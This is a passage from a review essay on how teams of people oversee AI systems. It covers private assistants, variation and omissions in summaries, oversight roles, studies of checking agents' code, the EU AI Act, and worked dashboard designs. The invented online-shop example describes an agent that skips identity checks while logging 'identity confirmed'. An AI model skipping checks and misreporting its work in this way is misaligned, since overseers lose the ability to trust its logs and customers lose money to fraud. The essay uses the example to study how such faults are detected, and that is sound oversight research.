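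The language models had the same advantage, since the researchers had brought the group together and given it a question. At the bank, someone would first have to call a meeting even though every view looked normal. A regular meeting would not depend on someone already being suspicious. Each person would report the oddest thing in their view before anyone said whether the system was working.

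## Teams whose members each work through their own AI assistant

The researchers in the hidden-profile experiments knew which facts each person held, but nobody knows this when colleagues read about their work through personal AI assistants. Two people may ask about the same log, get different accounts of it, and go into a meeting without knowing that the accounts differ. Teams that work this way are the closest existing equivalent to a team with AI-written role-filtered views, and researchers have only begun to study them.

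Three works deal with teams whose members each work through their own AI assistant. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) reports on a timed exercise. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) follows two research teams and also describes its authors' own workspace at Microsoft. *Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) proposes a way of working for software teams. The three works contain very little measurement, and many of their claims are participants' impressions or untested ideas.

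| | People | What the researchers recorded | What participants said | What remains a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sankaran and Banerjee | 12, in three teams | What teams did with 33 AI contributions | There was too much AI output to read and combine | Private AI sessions cut team members off from one another |
| Lindley and colleagues | 4 in one team, 7 in another | Five working sessions and some chats of the smaller team | Members thought they agreed while their interpretations drifted | Software should prompt teams to compare interpretations before a costly step |
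| Tacheny and colleagues | About 10 users at one company | 19 software changes, some unfinished | Most users viewed the method positively | Agents lengthen and shorten documents until the original intention is lost |

### Results that were hard to join up

In the research sprint, three teams of four AI researchers each had 100 minutes to produce a research paper. They could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot however they liked, while a silent observer in each team logged what happened to the AI's contributions. Of the 33 contributions logged, the teams accepted one and modified five. The observers recorded no decision on the other 27. Members may have decided privately or put the decision off, or the observers may have been too busy to write it down, so those 27 contributions did not necessarily go unchecked.

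The participants' remarks suggest that checking did suffer. All three teams complained about the amount of AI output they had to take in, and two said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". In one team, Claude drafted a summary of the hypothesis with so many unexplained acronyms that other members struggled to understand it. Another team decided after about half an hour not to use AI to design its experiment. When asked what they would change, the teams wanted to work through the stages one after another instead of in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

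Sankaran and Banerjee predict that, under equal time pressure, teams with private assistants will jointly check a smaller share of AI output than teams whose assistants share context. The sprint could not test this, because no team used a shared assistant or worked without AI, and nobody scored the papers for quality. Four people splitting up a paper with 100 minutes to finish it would probably struggle to combine their parts with or without AI.

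Lindley and colleagues studied seven members of a machine-learning research team through a workshop, interviews and a survey between February and June 2026. The members described times when everyone believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas of the priorities, the next steps or what would count as success. They often did not notice these differences until the next meeting. They also said that AI agents made this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person understood.

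This is weak evidence that AI causes such drift. The researchers relied on members' recollections and did not compare them with a period before the team used agents. The team also had ordinary reasons to drift apart, such as missed meetings and decisions nobody had written down. But the study gives a believable account of how a team can disagree without knowing it, even when its members meet every week.

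The evidence from the second team is more direct, because the researchers watched some of its sessions. Four people who worked with large sets of biological data used what they called question loops, in which an agent asked about a planned analysis one question at a time and the members discussed each answer. Once, three people gave three different answers to the same question. They must have disagreed already, but nothing had required them to state their assumptions to one another.

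The agreement they reached was not always recorded in the team's shared files. Colleagues who took over AI-generated code could often see what it did but not why. The files also did not highlight changes, and members did not always check them for updates. Lindley and colleagues had similar trouble in their own workspace, which held 186 meeting transcripts. Their written goals often stayed the same while their plans changed, so an agent could follow a goal that the team had already abandoned.

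### A document that one agent expands and another shortens

Tacheny and colleagues describe a person who asks an agent to turn a three-line request into a forty-page document. The next person asks a different agent to reduce it to five points. Nobody reads the full document, and the original intention is lost. They offer this as an argument and give no figures for how often it happens.

Suppose the bank's support manager writes three lines asking for an identity check in every conversation, including those that mix languages. Her agent adds pages on testing, security and staffing. The engineer's agent then picks the five points that matter most to an engineer and leaves out the mixed-language conversations. The manager and the engineer have read different versions under the same title, so each has reason to think that the other knows what the document asks for. The engineer would have seen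 the full request if the manager had forwarded her three lines.

Tacheny and colleagues propose a method in which a small group writes one shared statement of what a change should achieve. Specialists write their reviews before the group meets, so that they do not influence one another. This seems particularly sensible, since groups in the hidden-profile experiments did better when their members began with different opinions. People may use private assistants to think, but the resulting ideas count only once a person has written them into the shared statement. One person then operates the agents that change the product. A controlled comparison with groups of students is planned.

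### One shared assistant or one each

*Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in a small experiment with twenty computer science students. Each student solved programming problems once with a partner and an AI that both could see, once with a partner while each had a personal AI, and once alone with an AI.

| | Pair, one shared AI | Pair, a personal AI each | Alone with an AI |
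|---|---|---|---|
| AI suggestions used (measured) | 67% | 45% | 83% |
| Subtasks completed (measured) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| How disruptive the AI was, out of 7 (students' rating) | 2.71 | 6.18 | 6.01 |
| Responsibility felt for understanding suggestions before applying them, out of 7 (students' rating) | 6.05 | 2.60 | 2.80 |

A suggestion counted as used if students put it into their code, discussed it or asked the AI about it. One student complained that partners with personal AIs did not have "access to the same information" and so weren't working towards a shared goal. Another liked being able to check an idea privately before raising it.

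The students clearly preferred the shared AI, and they felt more obliged to understand its suggestions when a partner was watching. The amount they completed did not differ significantly, but with ten pairs and only one or two subtasks each, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. It also did not test whether pairs noticed faults.

Bringing people together around one AI does not always help. Sankaran and Banerjee cite a field experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap in which some pairs discussed a task and then had Copilot draft a document from the transcript. This procedure was associated with scores about five points lower on a 22-point scale, but the cause is uncertain because of the timing of the sessions, uneven dropout and a grading method sensitive to length.

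### How much summaries of the same material vary

A fixed filter returns the same items every time it runs on the same data, but two assistants' summaries of the same log can differ because the assistants have different instructions about their readers, or by chance.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, measured how assigning a model a role affects its summaries. They told two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, to summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court as a judge, a prosecutor or an attorney for one side, or gave them no role. Other models then listed the relevant facts in each decision and checked which ones each summary included. Summaries written in an attorney's role generally contained fewer of the facts than those written in a judge's role or with no role. Three people with Swiss legal training found the same pattern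 in ten cases.

The summaries did not lean strongly towards facts that helped the reader's side. In criminal cases, defence summaries included favourable facts at a rate only 1 to 4 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones, and the difference was about 5 points for summaries with no role. Yet the legally trained readers, who saw five of the criminal cases, judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries. Emphasis and wording presumably influenced the readers' judgements, as well as the choice of facts.

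The instructions explain part of this, because they required the attorneys' versions to begin with arguments for the client and to rebut the other side, while the judge's version had to begin with the facts. Instructions that gave only a job title might have had less effect. Cho and colleagues warn that role-based summaries could fragment people's shared understanding of a case, but they studied the summaries, not what readers understood from them.

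The effect of a role also depends on the model. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia that models wrote from memory under different editorial personas, such as left-leaning or conservative. When GPT-5-mini wrote about the same subject under different personas, the section headings overlapped by only 0.02 to 0.06 on the main topics, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). For Llama 3.3, the overlap was 0.77 to 0.98. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a paper on a tool for browsing these articles, reports that the persona changed what an article emphasised but not how often it was right. Two colleagues could therefore read equally accurate accounts and learn about different things, and checking each account's accuracy would not reveal this.

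Even when a role's name stays the same, an AI assistant's description of the role can vary. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave varying answers when asked in three separate conversations to describe "the persona of a clinician".

Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, measured chance variation by having three models summarise each document 100 times with identical instructions. For one news article, the average similarity between summaries by the same model ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the model, where 1 would mean that they matched. Automatic scores for factual agreement with the article varied far more, with one model's best and worst summaries 0.99 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap may be due as much to the scoring program as to the summaries, and all three models were much smaller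 than those behind commercial assistants. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that members of a legal team could reach different conclusions from such summaries, which is plausible but untested.

How much an assistant's answers vary also depends on the kind of question. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a test in which the model DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one paper eight times. The average similarity between answers was 0.66 overall, but 0.92 for factual questions such as the paper's publication details. Answers to open-ended questions varied more. The question an oversight team most needs answered, "Did anything unusual happen last night?", is open-ended.

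Cho and colleagues report more stability, since o1's repeated summaries for the same role and case received similar bias scores. But two summaries can get the same score while leaving out different facts. Also, the statistical test they cite compares the first, second and third runs as groups, and the groups would come out about equal even if individual summaries varied a great deal.

### Omissions that leave no mark

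*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that an omission from a summary, unlike a false statement, gives the reader nothing to check against the source. The paper proposes replacing one fact in the source with a plausible alternative, then calculating how likely a model would be to write the same summary from the altered source. That probability should drop sharply if the summary contains the fact, so if it hardly changes, the summary probably left the fact out. The test could be useful for known dangers, but someone has to choose which fact to test, and nobody at the bank would have thought of mixed languages.

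AI reviewers are not yet a reliable substitute. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models checking AI-written clinical notes were poor at spotting what was missing. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including different wording and more votes per note, but none made detection good enough to use. They also cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors.

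High accuracy figures can be misleading. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries from three web browsers and found that the source articles fully supported 82.8% of the sentences on average, which is better than earlier audits had suggested. But a summary can score 100% on this measure and still leave out the most important fact in the article.

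Omissions also weaken common ground. If the safety reviewer says "I've read this morning's summary", the engineer learns almost nothing about what the reviewer knows without reading that summary too, and cannot predict what tomorrow's will leave out. In *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, which draws on 16 interviews with designers, developers and other practitioners, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) class summarising among the uses of AI that do little to build shared understanding even between one person and the AI. Some teams ask the model to restate its assumptions. This could reveal that the model has the wrong idea of the reader's role, but it would not list the facts the summary left out.

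### What personalised assistants do well

Personalised assistants can help individuals. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) randomly assigned 331 people a generic, partly personalised or fully personalised assistant to help them write a marketing campaign for an invented company that sold lab-grown meat. The fully personalised assistant had a profile of the user's personality, thinking style and marketing experience, drawn from questionnaires and a chatbot interview.

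A language model rated the campaigns without knowing which assistant people had used. Campaigns written with the fully personalised assistant scored about 0.6 points higher on a 10-point scale than those written with the generic one. The model's ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of 200 human experts, and the advantage remained when other models rated the campaigns. Users also trusted the personalised assistant more, but Kelley and colleagues found no sign that trust explained the better campaigns or that users became significantly less critical.

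Of the people with the generic assistant, 72% thought it was tailored to their preferences, although only 8% of its replies showed any tailoring. In the other two groups, about 90% thought their assistant was tailored to them. People are evidently poor judges of whether an AI has adapted its account to them, so an oversight team should not expect its members to notice when it has.

Readers may also understand a personalised summary better. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people without medical training three health summaries written by experts. For three other topics, the participants first asked a chatbot questions, then read a summary based on that conversation. They averaged 9.8 points on comprehension questions after the personalised summaries and 9.0 after the experts' summaries. The conversation itself may have produced some of the gain. Participants' ratings of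 a summary had almost no relation to how well they understood it.

In a separate test, Chan and colleagues gave several models a profile of each reader. With the profile, GPT-5.2 provided 55% of the kinds of help readers had asked for, up from 33% without it. But a check against medical literature confirmed only 51% of its added explanations, down from 64%. An unconfirmed explanation may still be true, but an engineer who receives one about a safety fault would have to spend time checking it.

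Neither experiment measured whether a team could notice a problem. A marketing campaign can succeed even if no colleague has seen the information behind it, and a patient can understand a treatment without knowing what another patient read. These benefits matter to an oversight team because its members need to understand their own views, but they also need to combine what they know.

### When different accounts could help a team

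Variation between assistants can sometimes be useful. Kelley and colleagues had an AI write 100 campaigns alone. All of them scored 8 out of 10, but they were much more alike than the campaigns people wrote with AI. Among the best third of the campaigns people wrote, those written with personalised assistants were the most distinctive. Similarly, team members who all read the same summary may all miss the same thing.

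Suppose three people receive summaries of the same log, and each summary has a 40% chance of including a certain odd detail. If they all receive the same summary, the chance that anyone gets the detail is 40%. If they receive separate summaries that omit things independently, the chance that at least one person gets it is 78% (1 − 0.6³), but the chance that all three get it is only 6%. If each person who gets the detail has a 30% chance of mentioning it, it comes up in about 26% of discussions after a shared summary and 32% after separate ones.

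The advantage is small and depends on the assistants omitting details independently. It shrinks or disappears if all three use the same model and that model tends to overlook the same details. Role instructions can make matters worse. If they lead two of the three assistants to leave out this kind of detail every time, it comes up in only 12% of discussions. Chance differences between summaries may therefore help a team whose members talk to each other, but a shared misjudgement about what a role needs to know will hide the same facts from the same people every day.

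## How people oversee AI systems together today

Members of a team overseeing an AI system may have live dashboards, alerts, logs, test results and users' complaints as well as AI-written summaries. They usually see different combinations of these because they do different jobs. Researchers have described how organisations could divide this work and have measured how well one person checks an AI's output, but there is much less evidence on how well several people check it together.

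### Who watches, and through what

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, people watch individual outputs and can correct or stop them before they do harm. In systemic oversight, developers and engineers look at results over days or weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officers check that the system meets legal and contractual requirements and can order changes. The layers describe roles, so one person can work in more than one. A radiologist who corrects an AI's reading of a scan is overseeing it in real time, and also contributes to systemic oversight if they report that the AI keeps making the same mistake.

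The paper grew out of a 2025 seminar, and its examples are the researchers' own illustrations. In one, an AI scores recorded job interviews. The hiring manager sees each applicant's score, with warnings about poor sound and transcription errors. A technician sees a dashboard of accuracy and fairness measures for whole groups of applicants. A compliance officer judges whether the problems the other two report amount to unfair treatment, and so depends on them to recognise a problem first. In another example, the managers are a hospital committee that can limit an AI to certain groups of patients. Security staff, who would typically watch access logs and alerts about unusual requests, have no layer of their own, though Gaube and colleagues count attacks among the risks.

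People with diabetes already use automated insulin delivery, which divides the work in a similar way. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, and an algorithm adjusts an insulin pump. The patient's phone or pump shows the current glucose level, a trend arrow and the amount of insulin still active, and sounds an alarm if glucose is heading too low. The clinician uses a web portal such as Glooko or LibreView to see how long the patient's glucose was below the target range. The manufacturer's engineers look for patterns in combined data.

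Gaube and colleagues note that these records can leave out exercise and illness. Suppose a patient's glucose drops every Tuesday and Thursday evening after football. The patient treats each drop as it happens and may never notice the pattern. The clinician sees the pattern but doesn't know about the football, and might reduce the patient's insulin on every evening of the week. Both views are working properly, and one question at the next appointment would probably be enough to link the drops to football.

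### Four views of one air traffic system

The paper's most detailed example is air traffic control, where AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of possible collisions and recommends new routes. Each controller is responsible for one sector of airspace.

| Role | Main information | When they look | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Collision alerts and predicted routes in one sector, compared with radar and flight records | Continuously | Change or override a recommendation |
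| Supervisor | Traffic and workload across several sectors | Throughout a shift | Merge or split sectors, switch off a faulty tool |
| Safety engineers and developers | Error rates, logs of accepted and rejected recommendations, replays of incidents | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents | Correct, retrain or redesign the AI |
| Compliance officers | Incident reports, audits and combined logs | At set times, and after serious incidents | Demand evidence, suspend a system |

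Controllers talk to one another and to their supervisors all the time. Supervisors inform the design, safety and legal teams when there is an incident. A problem that nobody recognises as an incident may therefore not reach the engineers until their next review.

The table gives a rough estimate of what each role could notice under three faults. It assumes 20 sectors, with controllers in each overriding the AI about 10 times a shift. If overrides occur independently, the number in one sector will typically vary by about 3 from shift to shift, and the total of 200 by about 14. The figures in brackets give each increase in overrides as a multiple of this usual variation, and anything below about 2 would be easy to dismiss as chance.

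| Effect of the fault | Overrides in an affected sector | Overrides in all sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 extra in every sector | 12 instead of 10 (0.6) | 240 instead of 200 (2.8) |
| 20 extra in one sector | 30 instead of 10 (6.3) | 220 instead of 200 (1.4) |
| 3 extra in each of five sectors | 13 instead of 10 (0.9) | 215 instead of 200 (1.1) |

Someone watching the total could notice the first fault, and the controller on duty would almost certainly notice the second. The third would look normal to both of them. To find it, someone would have to check what the overrides had in common, and might learn that the extra ones all involved the same type of aircraft in strong wind.

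Gaube and colleagues give this job to experienced controllers, who are supposed to collect common themes in the AI's errors from colleagues in different sectors. This is sensible, and the hospital in Dallas and the radar crew over Iraq could have used someone in a similar role. But it depends on controllers remembering or recording why they overrode the AI, because a log of clicks would show that they did so 215 times but not why.

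### Sharing the work and sharing the blame

Gaube and colleagues think effective oversight often requires several people, because frontline staff, developers and compliance officers know different things. They warn that it can fail when responsibilities are unclear, for example between a controller and a supervisor. When they wrote out the roles in the hiring example, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The uncertainty in 1994 over who had to identify unknown aircraft was similar, but the researchers found this problem before anyone had relied on the arrangement.

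Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for noticing a problem. The relevant signs must be available, and the overseer must detect them and interpret them correctly. To act on the problem, the overseer must also be able to intervene, and an intervention that works in the situation must exist. A team can meet all five conditions and still fail if different members meet different ones. At the bank, the support manager has the complaints, the safety reviewer would know what a skipped identity check means, and the engineer can switch the assistant back to its old version. Gaube and colleagues mention coordination as part of the ability to intervene, but it matters just as much for noticing a problem. They leave open which signals each role should receive.

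Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked potential overseers what they would want from an interface. Twelve people with grading experience in computer science or psychology took part, in four groups of three. Each first had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, which allows about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking everything again themselves and comparing the results, and they soon realised that they could not finish. The groups then discussed what they needed and designed interfaces on paper. Faas and colleagues sorted their wishes into four needs:

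- a clear understanding of their own role and responsibilities;
- insight into what the AI does well and how it reaches its decisions;
- a meaningful contribution to the result;
- contact with other overseers and with the AI.

The first two are connected. One participant found it hard to concentrate on overseeing the system because they knew so little about it. Two groups left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark because these would have encouraged people to go back to marking every answer.

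Both computer science groups wanted to exchange unusual answers with other overseers. One designed a "Board of Shame" for funny or creative answers, and a participant said it would be a reason to bookmark every odd case. The group wanted the board mainly for fun, but it would also let colleagues compare strange cases. People may be more willing to post an answer because it is odd than to report it as a possible fault, since a report implies that they think something is wrong.

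All four groups decided that overseers should check only some of the answers. If three people separately choose a third of the 82 answers at random, nobody will read about 24 of them. In practice the number would probably be higher, because all the groups wanted to concentrate on similar cases, such as answers with full marks or none. Each overseer might also assume that a colleague had covered the rest. The workshops did not test this, and Faas and colleagues did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes anyone found.

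### How well one person checks an agent's work

Dividing the work helps only if each person's checks are reasonably good. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people who could program in Python checked an AI agent's work. Each person worked alone with the agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in the remaining two, it passed the tests despite a silent defect. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

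In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges, but it ignored the refunds. Running the provided example would not necessarily show this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result.

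| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code.)

In about half of the tasks, participants produced the evidence that would have exposed a defect, so the paper's conclusion that they never did is too strong. Most of the failures came earlier, when participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not recognize what it meant.

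Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed or failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. If a colleague says "I've checked it and I'm sure", the "I'm sure" therefore adds little. "I entered a charge and an equal refund, and the balance was zero" is far more useful, because others can tell what the check covered. The pilots of flight 294 had the same difficulty when they exchanged instructions without the readings they were based on.

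A second checker would help, but less than the average success rate suggests. The overall success rate was 39%. If three people checked every task independently and each had that chance of success, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. But success varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. With three checkers, those figures would rise to about 22% and 98%. Extra people with the same skills and the same view would catch nearly all of the easy defects but still miss most of the hard ones. Someone with different knowledge, such as a person from accounts who handles refunds every day, might improve the odds more.

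An obvious failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a warning on one person's screen would make that person more alert for a while, but not the rest of the team.

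The tasks were short and the defects were artificial. One participant admitted making less effort because the stakes seemed low. After seeing their results from the first half, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect.

### What developers say they do

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers describe how they supervise coding agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and most of the developers gave their agents small tasks, so the findings may not hold for agents that work alone for hours or days.

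The developers oversaw agents at four points. They set limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then agreed a plan with the agent, sometimes watched it work, and reviewed the result. Hardly anyone watched closely while the agent was working. Most relied on the review, and they used several shortcuts to get through it:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
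- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because nobody can read everything an agent produces. But in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, passing tests did not reveal the silent defects. The last shortcut is the riskiest, since developers check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer compared reports from two different agents and trusted them more when they agreed, which is reasonable only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

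The study is about individuals, but some of their accounts involve other people. One developer used an agent that another team had set up and did not know which model it ran on. If that team had changed the model, the developer might have noticed only that the agent's work got slightly worse. The team would have known about the change without seeing its effects. Another developer read every line of code because colleagues made decisions in meetings that depended on knowing exactly how it worked. Those colleagues presumably could not easily tell whether a developer had read every line or skimmed.

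A third developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests fully captured what the product manager wanted. At the bank, such tests would have to cover an identity check in a conversation that mixes two languages. The support manager might well have thought of this case, but support managers do not usually review software tests.

People may use the same words for different kinds of oversight. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, compared two online communities interested in AI agents and found that "human control" meant mainly technical limits in one and trust and legitimacy in the other.

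### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is the main law requiring human oversight of certain uses of AI. Its oversight rules cover systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit assessment, and AI built into products such as medical devices. The bank's assistant might not be covered if it only answers customers' questions, but it would be if it also assessed their creditworthiness.

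Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override it;
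- stop the system safely.

The law also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Another paragraph, reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 26*, lets deployers decide how to organise their own staff and resources for this purpose.

These provisions refer to "natural persons" in the plural, which allows for a team but does not require one. They do not specify what overseers must tell one another or whether anyone must have an overview of the system. An organisation could train each overseer very well and give each a clear screen, and still have nobody able to connect what they see. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that do less than this and point to an organisational chart as proof of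 oversight, though a chart shows who reports to whom and not who would see a fault.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than one person only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. Checking separately prevents the second person from simply agreeing with the first. However, the article does not require the two to use different evidence, and if both look at the same blurred photograph and confidence score, they may well make the same mistake.

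None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, one reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by then, so organisations still have no official European standard for human oversight.

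### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether an oversight team with role-filtered views can find a fault that no single view shows. Dissanayake and colleagues knew which faults were in the code, but their participants worked alone. Faas and colleagues brought overseers together to design an interface, not to find a fault by combining what they knew. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed people about their own habits. Gaube and colleagues described teams without observing any, but they cite a February 2026 study by Narayanan and Feigh that is closer to the question, on how dependence on AI and the abstraction of information affect human supervision in decision-making teams.

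The older experiments on displays and hidden profiles did study teams, but most of the participants knew what they had to find or decide.

A direct test would give people different jobs and have them run an AI system together for several sessions. In some sessions, the researchers would introduce an unannounced fault that left a weak trace in each person's view. Some teams would have only role-filtered views, others would also see selected items from their colleagues' screens, and others would see everything. The researchers would record whether the team found the fault, how long it took, and who first connected the traces. They would also need many sessions without a fault, because a team that investigated every oddity would find all the faults but have no time for other work.

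## A monitoring dashboard for an AI oversight team, worked through

Until someone runs that experiment, an organisation building a dashboard has to reason from accidents, older experiments and design guidance. It can do this by comparing several designs on the same fault. The example below and all its figures are invented.

### An invented fault at an online shop

An online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers and pay refunds. Before each refund, the customer must confirm a code that a separate identity service sends to their phone. An engineer, a finance lead and a compliance officer oversee the agent.

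On a Monday, an update makes the agent skip the identity check whenever a customer says the code has not arrived. The agent still writes "identity confirmed" in its log. Some of these customers are honest and have poor reception, but others are strangers who want the refund for somebody else's order.

| Role | This week | Usual week | Usual variation (standard deviation) | Obvious explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
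| Engineer | Conversations last 387 seconds on average | 400 seconds | 10 seconds | The update made the agent faster |
| Finance lead | 1,052 refunds | 1,000 | 40 | It was a busy week |
| Compliance officer | 124 complaints | 150 | 20 | Customers are happier |

Each figure is 1.3 standard deviations from its average, and a gap at least that large occurs by chance in about one week in five. But all three changes have the same cause, and two of them look like good news. The agent no longer spends minutes resending codes, it pays refunds that it would have refused before, and it no longer annoys people whose codes don't arrive.

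The dashboard also contains direct evidence of the fault. The compliance officer's page shows that customers confirmed 980 codes with the identity service. That is normal for a week, but the finance lead's page shows 72 more refunds than that. The engineer's page takes its figures from the agent's log, so it shows an identity check for every refund.

### Four designs for the same week

Suppose each role has 12 figures to follow, and each figure takes about ten seconds to read. All three people read their pages once a day, five days a week.

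With separate views, each person sees only those 12 figures. They can work quickly and would notice a large change in any of their own figures. This week, nobody has a reason to ask a colleague anything.

If everyone has the same view, each person sees all 36 figures. The evidence is on every screen, but someone has to find two numbers on a long page and subtract one from the other. Two-thirds of the page concerns other people's jobs, and some of it may be private. The designer may also be tempted to take every figure from the agent's log because it is the most convenient source. Every screen would then show that the agent had checked every customer.

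A common core with role panels puts the same five items at the top of each person's page, above their own 12. At the shop, the five could be which version of the agent is live, conversation length, refunds, complaints and the state of the monitoring tools. This layout is a form of the abstracted shared display that did well in the air-defence game. All three people can see that three figures moved after Monday's update, but they still have to suspect that faster service and fewer complaints could be bad signs.

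The fourth design keeps the separate views and adds a comparator that checks the agent's log against the identity service every night. On the first day, it would find about 150 checks in the log and 140 confirmed codes in the identity service. It would also raise some false alarms, for example when the two systems count a late-night refund on different days. If the comparator makes ten such comparisons and each gives a false alarm on one working day in 50, the team has to deal with one false alarm a week, which we assume takes 20 minutes.

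| Design | What it would catch | What it would miss | Time for all three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate views | A large change in one figure | This fault, unless the right people happen to talk | 30 minutes a week |
| One identical view | Possibly this fault | Details lost among 36 figures, and errors in a source that the whole page relies on | 90 minutes |
| Common core with role panels | Possibly this fault, with less searching | Patterns in figures outside the core | 43 minutes |
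| Separate views with a comparator | This fault, probably within a day | Faults for which there is no second source, or for which nobody set up a comparison | 50 minutes |

The comparator does best here because somebody thought to compare the two counts. Software that looked for weeks in which several figures move at once would not need anyone to foresee the fault, but it would struggle to detect this one. If the three figures normally vary independently, their combined distance from their averages will be at least this large in about one week in six. A program already looking for shorter conversations, more refunds and fewer complaints would find a combined shift this large in only about one week in 80. The data can therefore support a suspicion of skipped checks if someone already has it, but they are not unusual enough to prompt that suspicion.

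### When two displays are better than one

The agent's log and the identity service both count identity checks. The shop could put one of these counts on everyone's page, or give one to the engineer and the other to the compliance officer. Splitting them this way makes it more likely that somebody has a wrong figure, but it gives the team another figure to compare it with.

Suppose each display is wrong on a given day with probability q, independently of the other. If exactly one is wrong, the team notices the difference with probability c. If both are wrong, the team notices nothing. The probability of an unnoticed error is then

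2q(1 − q)(1 − c) + q².

The first part is the chance that exactly one display is wrong and nobody notices, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. With one common display, the probability is simply q. Two displays are better if

2q(1 − q)(1 − c) + q² < q.

Dividing by q and subtracting q from both sides gives 2(1 − q)(1 − c) < 1 − q. Dividing by 1 − q gives 2(1 − c) < 1, so c must be greater than one half for any q between 0 and 1. Two displays produce twice as many wrong readings as one, so a team has to catch more than half of the differences to benefit from the second display.

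| Unnoticed errors in 1,000 days | Each display wrong on 2% of days | Each display wrong on 20% of days |
|---|---|---|
| One common display | 20 | 200 |
| Two displays, no difference noticed | 40 | 360 |
| Two displays, half of differences noticed | 20 | 200 |
| Two displays, 90% of differences noticed | 4 | 72 |
| Two displays, every difference noticed | 0.4 | 40 |

If people rely on talking to each other, c may not reach one half. If the engineer and the compliance officer discuss identity checks on 60% of days, and would notice a difference in 70% of those discussions, c is 0.42 and they would be better off with one display. If a comparator detects 98% of differences and somebody follows up 90% of its warnings, c is 0.88. However, c still depends on people as well as software. On flight 294 the comparator detected the difference, but as far as anyone knows neither pilot noticed its warning.

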